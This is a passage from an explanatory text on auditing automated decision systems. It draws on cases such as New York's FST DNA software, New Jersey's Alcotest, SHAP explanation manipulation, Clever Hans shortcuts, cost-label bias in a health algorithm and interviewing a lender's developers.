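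New York City's crime lab provides the clearest example of why the second check matters. From 2011 it used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), on DNA mixtures from several people. FST calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(*E* | *H*ₚ) / Pr(*E* | *H*d)

Here *E* is the DNA evidence, *H*ₚ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and *H*d is the hypothesis that the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 supports *H*ₚ, and a ratio below 1 supports *H*d. FST calculates a ratio for each of 15 places on the genome, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together.

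The lab refused for years to show its code to defendants. Richard Torres, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, says a colleague there wrote a program to do the same calculations. Its results matched FST's on many of the lab's own test samples but not all, and the lawyers couldn't tell which program was wrong. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the lab to give the code to the defence in a gun case. Nathaniel Adams, who co-wrote the declaration, reviewed the code and found that FST did not calculate its results the way the lab had described.

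*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar et al., 2019) explains the function responsible. At each locus, it adds up the frequencies of the observed genetic variants in each of four reference populations. If the total reaches 97% in any of them, the function deletes the locus from the calculation. The total should never exceed 100%, but it sometimes did, and deleting the locus avoided the problem.

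Deleting a locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. Suppose the ratios for 14 loci multiply to 50 and the fifteenth locus has a ratio of 0.01. With all 15 loci, the result is 0.5, which is slight support for the suspect's absence. Without the fifteenth, it is 50, which counted as "moderate" support for the suspect's presence on the lab's scale.

To measure the effect, Matthews and colleagues ran FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures from the lab's validation study. The function deleted data in 104 of them, or 23.7%. They then made 28,000 comparisons between 40 of the affected mixtures and 700 people whose DNA was not in them. The verbal strength of the result changed in 115 of these comparisons. Four results that had correctly pointed away from a person, and one that had been neutral, now pointed towards that person.

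Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results against innocent people, which is a stronger claim than their counts support. FST wrongly pointed towards someone in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons, with or without the function, although nine of those results were stronger than "limited" with it, compared with five without. The function made individual results wrong in both directions, and a defendant could not tell whether it had affected the evidence in his case.

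According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the lab had used FST in about 1,350 cases. One of its technical leaders acknowledged that staff had found a mathematical problem soon after casework began in 2011 and had part of the program rewritten. They did not tell the state commission that had approved FST, or run another full validation. The lab dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic and still defended the program, although it had already replaced it. In *People v Williams* (2020), the New York Court of Appeals held that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without a hearing on whether scientists accepted the method. The court upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong enough.

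Tests had made the defence lawyers suspicious, but they needed the code to find the cause. Matthews and colleagues also needed the code to measure the effect, because they had to switch off one function and leave everything else unchanged.

### A breath tester that passed its tests

Police in New Jersey used a breath tester called the Alcotest, made by Draeger, to prove drunk driving. Draeger at first kept its source code from the defence, so the retired judge whom the Supreme Court of New Jersey had appointed to examine the device had to rely on tests with solutions of known alcohol content. On that basis, the judge found the device reliable. Draeger later joined the case, and the court sent the matter back so that experts could examine the code. *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the court's opinion, sets out what the experts found.

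The Alcotest measures each breath sample twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell. After two samples it has four readings, and it reports the lowest. If the samples disagree too much, the officer takes a third, which makes six readings. The programmer had left room in memory for only four, so the program corrupted the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was the lowest, the device reported the next lowest instead.

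The following invented readings, in percent blood alcohol, show how much could depend on this:

| Sample | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Second | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.082 | 0.081 |

The second and third samples agree, so the correct result is their lowest reading, 0.079, which the device truncates to 0.07, below the legal limit of 0.08. With the error, the device skips 0.079, uses 0.081 and reports 0.08, which is enough for a conviction.

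Tests with known solutions were unlikely to reveal the error, because repeated measurements of the same solution tend to agree, so no third sample is needed. The court estimated that as many as 5% of drivers would normally need one. The error changed the result for only some of these drivers, and nobody established how many. The state had also doubled the permitted disagreement between samples, which made third samples rarer and the error even harder to detect.

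The court still found the Alcotest reliable, subject to conditions. Because the printed reports listed all six readings correctly, the court ordered the state to recalculate the result in every pending case that had a third sample. It also ordered the state to have the program corrected, but the police never received the corrected version. In a later order, *State v. Chun* (2013), the court accepted that the new version would make the state's database of test results unusable, and let the police keep using the old one and do the recalculation on worksheets.

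The two independent experts who had examined the code also failed to recognise a routine that adjusts the fuel-cell reading when the cell shows signs of age, by up to a quarter of the gap between that reading and the infrared one. A Draeger programmer disclosed the routine near the end of his testimony. The court thought the adjustment scientifically sound, but conceded that it undercut Draeger's marketing, which had presented the two measurements as independent. Draeger's account of how its device worked was therefore wrong, even though the court considered the results correct.

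A defence expert reported thousands of programming errors in the Alcotest. The court examined four main issues and found that only the memory error could produce a wrong report. An assessor who finds a fault in a lender's code likewise has to run cases through the code to learn whether the fault changes any decision or letter.

### Code without the weights

Programmers wrote the rules in FST and the Alcotest by hand. But a reader who follows the lender's program to `model.predict` will find only general instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, because the rule is in the model's weights.

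The social network X has published its recommendation code more than once. The first release, in 2023, when X was still called Twitter, left out the training data and model weights, but people had written much of the system by hand. The newsletter helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, describes hundreds of hand-made features and a scoring scheme in which a reply that the post's author engaged with counted for about +75 and a report for about −369. Anyone could work out from these numbers that one report cancelled almost five such replies.

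X released a new system on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, the owner of X, had promised all the code that determines which posts and advertisements users see, with updates every four weeks and notes on what had changed. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes the system's central component, Phoenix, a model based on the language model Grok. Phoenix uses what a user has liked, replied to, read and blocked to predict how that user will react to each post. It replaces nearly all the hand-written rules.

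*X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an unsigned web analysis of a May 2026 release, lists a small two-layer demonstration model and notes that X withheld the weights of the real one. It also counts only two entries in the change history, which would do little to show an outsider what had changed since January. The new code is simpler than the old but reveals less about why a user saw a particular post, because Phoenix's prediction that the user would react to it depends on weights that outsiders don't have.

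The lender's code has the same limitation, but it can settle part of the dispute. It shows whether the model receives the postcode and whether any rule acts on the score afterwards. If no such rule exists, any effect of the postcode must come from the model, and the assessor has to query the model or study its weights. Bordt and colleagues suggest that a society unwilling to leave the lender any discretion would have to ban black-box models for such decisions and require models simple enough to interpret directly.

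### Whether disclosure is necessary or sufficient

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair.

One argument that reading source code is not enough rests on a mathematical limit to what anyone can predict from a program's text. Suppose a tool could read any program and determine whether it would ever deduct points for a postcode. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* and makes the deduction only if *P* finishes. The tool's answer for the new program would tell us whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this for every program, so the tool cannot exist.

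Reading the source code also has practical limits. A provider may disclose one version and run another. Some programs draw random numbers or depend on outside data, so the same code can give different results. With a trained model, the code contains little of the rule that determines its outputs.

They argue that disclosure is often unnecessary, because cryptographic methods could let a lender prove that it applied one fixed rule to everybody without revealing the rule. They add that publication can do harm, for instance by helping tax cheats avoid an audit.

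The mathematical limit rules out a tool that works on every possible program, but a reviewer has to understand only one, and the nine lines above are not hard to follow. A reviewer who can run the code can also test how it behaves. The practical objections are stronger. The experts who overlooked the Alcotest's fuel-cell routine had access to the code, and X's releases show how little code may reveal about a model.

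Some companies have claimed that disclosing source code is unnecessary. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cybergenetics, which makes a DNA program called TrueAllele, argues that releasing code doesn't help to assess reliability because nobody uses the text in testing. Adams and Matthews reply that complex scientific software often contains hidden errors that are difficult to detect by other means. They note that by January 2021 the makers of STRmix, a rival program, had disclosed 14 coding faults that affected likelihood ratios in versions used for casework.

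FST is the best evidence against Google and Cybergenetics, and it also bears on the cryptographic proposal. The lab could have proved that it ran the same program in every case, but that program would have included the function that deleted loci. To expose the function, the lab would have had to write down its published method precisely enough for someone to check the program against it. Similarly, a proof that the lender applied a fixed rule to everybody doesn't show that "low income", the reason given in its letter, is an honest description of that rule.

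### What a review costs

TrueAllele has roughly 170,000 lines of code, according to the Associated Press (2021). The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports an estimate by TrueAllele's inventor that one person, reading 10 lines an hour, would need about eight and a half years to review it. Defence lawyers dispute this estimate. Adams and Matthews cite research that puts careful reading at about 200 lines an hour, at which rate the review would take 850 hours, or about five months. They add that nobody reviews such a program from start to finish, and that analysis tools speed up the work.

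The amount of work also depends on the question. An assessor checking one refusal letter needs to follow only the code that processed that application, but an assessor trying to rule out every hidden override has to examine the whole program.

Language models can make a first reading much faster. The unsigned analysis of X's May release appeared on the day of the release, and its writers had already given the code to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. If a model points to a suspicious branch, an assessor can confirm it in minutes by running a case through it. But if the model finds nothing, the assessor still has to consider what it may have overlooked, as the human experts did with the Alcotest. Models are therefore likely to save more time in proving a letter false than in establishing that it is true.

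Someone still has to pay for experts. New Jersey replaced its breath testers with a newer Alcotest, and in 2023 the state's highest court chose one driver's case to decide whether the new model was reliable. She asked the court to make the state pay her experts, but it refused, and she withdrew her challenge after more than two years of motions, mostly about money (New Jersey Courts, *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*, 2025). In December 2025 the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the device was reliable, and prosecutions that relied on it resumed.

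## Examining the training data

If the lender's model penalises a postcode and no programmer wrote that rule into the code, the penalty probably came from the training data. The training data might be a table of 200,000 past loans, with one row per loan. Most of the columns hold answers from the application form, and the last column records whether the borrower repaid. The model learns to predict this last column, which researchers call the label.

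An assessor who has the table can start by counting defaults. If borrowers in the applicant's district defaulted far more often than borrowers elsewhere with the same income, the model had a real pattern to learn. If the table holds only 12 loans from the district and 5 of them defaulted, the model may have generalised from defaults that happened by chance. If the district's borrowers repaid as reliably as borrowers elsewhere, the assessor should go back to the code and look again for a typed list.

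### Recalculating the explanation

The data also allow an assessor to redo the lender's SHAP calculation. The code review showed that the postcode's contribution drops to zero when everyone in the reference data comes from the applicant's own district. A simpler model makes it easier to see what an assessor should check:

score = income − 20 × flag

Income is in thousands of euros, and the flag is 1 for applicants from a penalised district and 0 for everyone else. The refused applicant earns 30 and lives in such a district, so their score is 10. As before, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average.

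| Reference data | Average income | Average flag | Average score | Contribution of income | Contribution of postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 0.3 | 34 | −10 | −14 | −24 |
| Applicant's own postcode | 32 | 1 | 12 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Hand-picked sample | 50 | 0.8 | 34 | −20 | −4 | −24 |

The applicant's score and the decision are the same throughout. The total is always the applicant's score minus the average score in the reference data, so changing the reference data changes the gap being explained. This person scored 24 points below the average for all applicants, but the gap with the neighbours is only 2 points because they have the same penalty. An assessor who sees such a small total should ask what the lender compared the applicant with.

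The hand-picked sample is harder to spot. Its average score is 34, the same as in the full set, so the total is again −24. But it contains too many well-paid people from penalised districts, which shifts most of the attribution from postcode to income.

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, worked out how far a company could take this kind of selection. In their scenario, an auditor has the model's outputs for everyone in the company's dataset and can see that one group scores lower. The company replies that the model does not rely on group membership and that other inputs account for the gap. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the inputs, with the favoured group as the reference data. For privacy reasons the company hands over only a sample of records from each group. (Sampling is normal here. Common tools in the SHAP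 software pick 100 records at random from any larger reference set.)

The company samples the disadvantaged group honestly. For each record in the favoured group, it first calculates how much group membership would contribute if that record served as the comparison. In a complicated model, this amount varies from person to person. The company then selects more of the records that make the contribution small, while keeping the spread of scores in the sample close to that in the full data.

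Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks with samples of 200 records. On the COMPAS data and a Portuguese bank's marketing records, the median attack cut the contribution of the sensitive input by about 90%. On US census data and a dataset of crime in US communities, the median cut was about 50%. The auditor used two standard statistical tests to compare the scores in each sample with those in the full dataset, and consistently failed to detect the attacks.

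The experiment's design partly explains that failure, because the company searched for samples that would pass those same tests, and the tests used only scores. An auditor with the full records could draw a random sample instead of relying on the company's. The attack is therefore a good argument for access to the data. It also shows that reproducing an explanation proves little when the provider supplied the records used to reproduce it.

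Even the full data don't determine which reference set is the right one. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with the source code and training data can still say little about whether an explanation is correct, beyond checking its internal consistency. They are right about the exact size of a contribution, since there is no mathematical reason to choose −14 over −4. But an assessor can judge the letter without knowing the exact size, because changing the flag from 1 to 0 raises this applicant's score by 20 points whatever the reference data. A letter implying that the postcode made no difference is therefore false.

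### Shortcuts nobody intended

Training rewards a model for predicting the label by any means the data allow. Sometimes the easiest means is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' facial expressions, and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

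The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers that did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They calculated heatmaps, a form of feature attribution that colours each pixel of an image by its contribution to the output. For one classifier, a neural network, the pixels that contributed most were on the horse and rider. For the other, an older kind of model, they were mostly in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small tag naming their source.

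About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of that category. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older model's evidence for a horse weakened sharply. When they pasted one onto a photo of a Ferrari, the model classified the car as a horse. Accuracy figures had not revealed the problem because the test photos came from the same collection and had the same tags.

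A similar accident could happen at the lender. Suppose that whenever a borrower defaulted, the collections department re-entered the loan by hand and rounded the income to the nearest thousand. Round incomes would then be more common among defaulted loans in the training data, and the model would learn to penalise them. If an applicant who entered 30,000 were refused, the letter would give low income as the reason, because the income field lowered the score. An assessor who raised the income to 41,250 would see an approval and conclude that the letter was right, even though 41,000 would have led to another refusal. Few people would think of trying both, but anyone who compared the incomes for repaid and defaulted loans could notice that those for defaulted loans all end in three zeros.

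Nobody can look at everything this way, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search. Their method, SpRAy, calculates a heatmap for every image of a given class and groups similar heatmaps, and a person then inspects the groups. For the older model's horse pictures it found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. It also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when checking its heatmaps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. At the lender, the same method might find a group of refusals that SHAP attributed to income even though the incomes ranged from 15,000 to 90,000.

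Without the data, an assessor would have to hope that the explanations revealed the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations do this by deliberately building shortcuts into models. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a model to estimate age. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

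Feature attributions highlighted the tag on X-rays that had it. But they also tended to highlight it for models that ignored it, so an assessor could easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. The methods performed poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a visible mark, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Classifiers that relied on a shortcut got a median rating of 4 when participants saw no explanation. With each of the three explanation methods, participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave these classifiers a median of 3, so they doubted them but did not reject them. Among participants who had been warned, the median fell to 2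 with only one method. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so it helps only people who already suspect a shortcut.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect shortcuts that the user does not suspect. Whether or not they can, an assessor with the data can look for possible shortcuts directly, for instance by measuring how well each column alone predicts the label and asking about any that does surprisingly well.

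Somebody then has to decide which of these patterns are shortcuts, and Adebayo and colleagues say that this ultimately takes expertise in the subject. A hospital tag obviously has no bearing on a child's age, but it is less obvious that a pneumonia model should not count asthma in a patient's favour when the hospital's own records link asthma to better outcomes.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

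An assessor who has both the data and the training code can test the explanation method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple way to do this. In the lender's case, the assessor would shuffle the last column of the table, so that each past loan is paired with another borrower's outcome, and train a second model of the same type on the shuffled data. The assessor would then run the lender's explanation program on both models for the same applicants.

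Shuffling destroys any real connection between income and repayment. The second model can only memorise chance patterns, so its explanations should look quite different from those of the first. If the program still gives low income as the reason for most people, it would do so whatever the model had learned, so the letters provide no evidence about the model.

Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to image classifiers, including one that recognises handwritten digits. They trained each model until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then measured how similar its heatmaps were to those of a model trained on the true labels. Plain gradients and GradCAM gave clearly different heatmaps for the two models. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit for the model trained on shuffled labels, even though those labels were unrelated to the digits in the images.

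Two more methods gave mixed results. The signs of the contributions changed, so pixels that had counted for the digit now counted against it. But the outline of the digit was still visible, and someone judging by eye could have taken such a heatmap for a good explanation. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture, produces very similar images without using a model or training data.

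A companion test replaces the model's weights with random numbers, so it does not need the training data. Guided Backpropagation also failed this test, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depended on the images used. The method passed on tasks designed to control for this. An assessor should therefore run these tests on the provider's own data rather than rely on a published list of good and bad methods.

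Bordt and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that SHAP's explanations hardly distinguished a working breast-cancer classifier from one trained on random labels. A bad result is stronger evidence than a good one, because a method whose explanations change after the labels are shuffled is at least responding to something in the model but may still identify the wrong input.

### What the model was taught to predict

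An explanation can correctly name the inputs that mattered but misstate what the output means. Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to select patients for extra care, such as a dedicated team of nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and it did not use race as an input.

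Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital with the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. They then simulated a fairer selection, in which sicker Black patients just below a threshold replaced healthier white patients just above it until the two were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

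The cause was the label the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was a patient's costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted these about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty can make it harder to get care, and patients' trust in doctors or doctors' treatment of them may also differ by race. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

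To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in whether they predicted total costs, avoidable costs such as emergency visits, or the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at predicting costs. Patients in its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

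Suppose a patient had asked why they were not in the programme, and the hospital had answered that their few specialist visits in the past year indicated low medical needs. A SHAP calculation could have confirmed that the low number of visits lowered the score. The answer would still have misled the patient, because the score measured expected spending rather than medical needs. Feature attributions cannot reveal this kind of error because they divide the score among the inputs without showing what the score measures.

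Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and could link them to each patient's later costs and diagnoses. They write that without the training data, objective and method of prediction, "we can only guess as to the actual mechanisms". That is slightly stronger than their study requires, since they trained their three models on the hospital's records rather than the manufacturer's national data. They needed only one fact from the manufacturer, that the label was cost, and enough medical data from the hospital to see why that mattered. Even without that fact, the scores would have aroused suspicion, because they matched later costs in both groups but not later illness.

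Later work suggests that checking the label does not take many records either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that compares possible labels to find the one that distorts least. On a healthcare dataset with the same choice of labels, it needed 1,024 patients (3% of the data), half of them Black and half white. But the assessor needs the alternative labels for those patients, and a manufacturer that recorded only costs could not supply them. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model selects when its label is a poor stand-in for need.

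The lender's label needs the same scrutiny. "Did not repay" may mean a loan that the lender wrote off or a single late instalment. The lender might even have used its loan officers' past decisions as the label, in which case the model predicts whom an officer would have turned down. If officers avoided certain districts, the model will score applicants from those districts lower, and a low score will not be evidence that the applicant would have failed to repay.

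### Tracing an output to its sources

With a small model, an assessor can test directly which records a decision depended on by removing some and retraining. If a model trained without the loans from the refused applicant's district approves the applicant, the refusal depended on those loans. Training often involves some randomness, so the assessor should first retrain several times on the complete table to see how much the applicant's score varies when no records are removed.

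Doing this for every record separately would mean 200,000 rounds of training. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let *L*(*z*) be the model's error on a training record *z*, *L*(*t*) its error on the case *t* that the assessor is investigating, and ∇*L* the gradient of each error with respect to the weights. If the training set has *n* records, then removing *z* changes the error on *t* by approximately

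(1/*n*) · ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *H* is a table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A large positive value means the model would have done worse on *t* without *z*. The calculation needs the weights as well as the data. It also assumes that training reached a minimum and that removing *z* shifts the weights only slightly, neither of which is guaranteed for a neural network. Training-point ranking, one of the methods that participants used in the dog-breed study, relies on influence functions. It did not help them reject the faulty classifiers.

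The other difficulty is size. For a model with a billion weights, *H* has a billion times a billion entries. Researchers use approximations, but in *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider influence functions unworkable for language models trained on trillions of tokens (words or word fragments).

The OLMoTrace system looks for matching text instead. It covers the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data in full. The largest model's data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace finds every stretch of a model's response that also occurs word for word in the data and is not part of a longer match. It keeps the stretches made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation.

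Scanning 4.6 trillion tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues sort the data in advance. The program can then look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. A search that halves the remaining entries at each step needs only about 42 steps to find one place among 4.6 trillion. In a test on 98 conversations, tracing a response took 4.5 seconds on average. A language model graded the results for relevance from 0 to 3, and the top document averaged 1.82, so even the best match was often only loosely related.

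A match also does not show that the document caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. In one of their examples, an OLMo model correctly solved a mathematics competition problem, and one step of its calculation appeared verbatim in the post-training data. This is weak evidence that the model copied the step rather than worked it out, because the step was the standard formula for choosing 4 things out of 10, which many textbooks contain.

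Searches for exact text can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. It had an advantage on snippets of 7 tokens, because such short snippets rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer came first. OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method, HST, at ranking the right document highly. An assessor who finds no match therefore cannot conclude that the model composed the code itself.

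OLMoTrace works for any language model whose provider has the complete training data, so a company with a closed model could run it on an assessor's behalf. Outsiders can run it themselves only if the data are open, as OLMo's are. Otherwise they have to trust that the company has searched everything.

### Limits of the data

The same data can yield different models, so a pattern in the table shows only what the lender's model could have learned. The assessor still has to query the model or examine its weights to find out whether it learned that pattern. The source tag became evidence against the horse classifier only when adding the tag to a picture of a car changed the classifier's output.

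According to Cen and Alur, auditors often do not need access to everything that went into a model, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to the details of each. That is reasonable for a yearly bias audit of hiring tools. But someone assessing a refusal letter has only one model and one stated reason to check, and the details of that model may determine whether the reason is accurate.

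Large models are trained on more data than anyone can read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 26,000 years to read the training text of the largest OLMo model. Even in PASCAL VOC, a public collection of only 9,963 photographs, the tags had gone unnoticed. An assessor has to search for something specific or use a program such as SpRAy to sort the material first.

Providers may offer a summary instead, and some laws require no more than that. How useful it is depends on the question. One sentence can disclose that a health algorithm predicts costs, and a few averages are enough to recalculate SHAP for a model that only adds up weighted inputs, provided the averages are right. But a summary of PASCAL VOC would have listed the number and sources of the horse pictures and could not have mentioned the tags, because its writers didn't know about them. The same goes for the lender's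 rounded incomes. Even an assessor who finds them in the full table will have to ask the collections department how they got there.

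## Questioning developers and consulting domain experts

Suppose the assessor asks the collections department why the incomes on defaulted loans end in three zeros. A clerk explains that the old computer system required staff to retype the income before closing a bad loan, and that they rounded it because nobody seemed to use the figure. The assessor could not have found this cause in any file, because the clerk did not know that a model would learn from that column and the developers did not know that anyone had retyped it.

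Questioning developers can also reveal what experts missed when reading the code. In the New Jersey breath-tester case, two experts overlooked the fuel-cell adjustment in the source code, and it was discovered only when a Draeger programmer testified.

### Why the system is built as it is

By this stage the assessor may know exactly how many points the lender's model deducts for a postcode. That explains the decision, but not why the lender gave the model the postcode at all, or why it chose this label and this cut-off.

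The lender's aim matters most. A lender that wants to avoid losses will train its model to predict default. One that wants the largest profit may train it to predict profit per applicant, and then careful borrowers can score badly because they repay early and so pay little interest. If the second lender sends such a person a letter saying they are a poor credit risk, the letter is false even if it lists the inputs that lowered the score. Budgets also shape a model. People with short credit histories might score better if the lender bought records of their rent payments, and a developer may remember a manager rejecting that as too expensive.

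Staff also know what happens to a score after the model produces it. One lender may refuse everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while another passes everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. The loan officer may refuse an applicant for their own reasons, and in that case even a perfect explanation of the model would not explain the refusal.

A hypothetical case from the legal literature shows why it matters what developers tried and dropped. A lender's model uses applicants' social media activity and rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. If a lawyer asks the engineer how this activity relates to repaying a loan, she can only answer that the two are correlated in the data. She may have a better answer if the lawyer asks why her team used it. The team may have trained the model with and without this input and found a smaller gap between the groups with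 it, or a more obvious input may have worked equally well but cost too much to collect. A judge might accept the first reason and not the second, but could not have learned either from the finished model.

Developers also know which faults they decided to accept. Technical staff at New York's crime lab knew about a mathematical problem in FST soon after casework began, years before a defence expert read the code.

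Developers usually can't explain an individual output of a trained model. A developer who says that low income caused a refusal has either run an explanation method, which the assessor can also run, or guessed. Paired queries are better evidence of what caused the refusal, even if the developer is senior.

### Whom to ask, and what

National audit offices, which check how governments spend money and carry out policy, drew up questions of this kind early on. In November 2020 the offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint white paper on auditing machine learning in public administration. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, mentions a tool that lets auditors assemble a questionnaire for the system they are auditing.

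One risk the offices identified is a gap between the people who commission a model and the people who build it. According to the UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, the two are almost never the same, and the owners may not tell the developers what they need. Developers often concentrate on improving a numerical score and neglect fairness or legal compliance. An assessor should therefore ask the owner what they requested, and separately ask the developer what they were aiming for. If the owner remembers forbidding any stand-in for ethnicity and the developer remembers only an accuracy target, the assessor has a likely reason why the postcode stayed in the model.

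It is less clear how much technical knowledge the questioner needs. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, chief data scientist of the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, writes that an auditor does not necessarily need specialist knowledge of AI and can learn a lot from simple questions, such as whether the project had a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. But he assumes that the agency has ample documentation and staff who understand the model. The National Audit Office expects auditors to know common programming languages and use suitable software. For a refusal letter, the National Audit Office's standard is safer, because an assessor who can't read an experiment log has to take the developer's word for its contents.

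At the lender, four people would cover most of the ground.

| Person | What to ask | Where to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Project owner | What was the score meant to achieve? Who set the cut-off at 600, and what other values did they consider? | Project brief, minutes, test results at other cut-offs |
| Data engineer | Where does each column come from? Who types it in, and what happens to blanks? | The data themselves, the preparation code, contracts with data suppliers |
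| Model developer | Which inputs did you try and drop? Which faults did you know about at release? Who chose the reference data for the letters? | Experiment logs, version history, list of reported bugs |
| Loan officer | When do you overrule the score? What do you tell people who ask why you refused them? | Past cases in which the officer and the score disagreed, letters to applicants |

The assessor should read the files and run the first queries before interviewing anyone, because this leads to better questions and because questions reveal what the assessor intends to test. It helps to interview people one at a time and to ask about events, since the answers provide dates and names that the assessor can look up. For example, "What happened the last time you changed the cut-off?" is more useful than "Is the model fair?", which invites an opinion. For each important answer, the assessor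 should find out whether the person did the thing, saw it or only heard about it, and which record would show it.

Suppose the project owner says that the lender set the cut-off at 600 to keep defaults below 3%. The developer's log contains these results from before the launch:

| Cut-off | Applicants approved | Approved borrowers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 71% | 2.9% |
| 600 | 58% | 2.1% |
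| 640 | 44% | 1.5% |

A cut-off of 560 would have met the target and approved many more people, so the owner's reason does not explain why the cut-off was 600. When the assessor shows the owner the table, the owner remembers that the branches were short of staff that spring and could not have handled so many loans. The applicant from the code review, who scored 585 after the postcode deduction, would have received the loan with a cut-off of 560. The applicant was therefore refused partly because of a staff shortage that may have ended long ago.

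The owner may not have lied, since people tend to remember the respectable reason for a decision and after a few years may remember nothing else. The second answer also needs checking, here against staffing records. A colleague's confirmation adds little if both people heard it at the same meeting. An email from the week of the decision is better evidence than either person's memory.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

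The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) put a long list of such questions to nine public bodies and described the procedure in its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). The auditors asked each body to explain, risk by risk, how it kept its algorithm under control, and to support every answer with documents. At least two auditors judged the answers. The team then sent its assessment to the body for comment and judged the answers again, taking into account the reply and any new documents.

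The auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk unless other safeguards or the circumstances reduced it. One high remaining risk on an important point was enough to fail an algorithm. The auditors asked, among other things, whether the organisation had recorded the reasons for its design choices and whether it depended on outside experts who would take their knowledge with them when they left.

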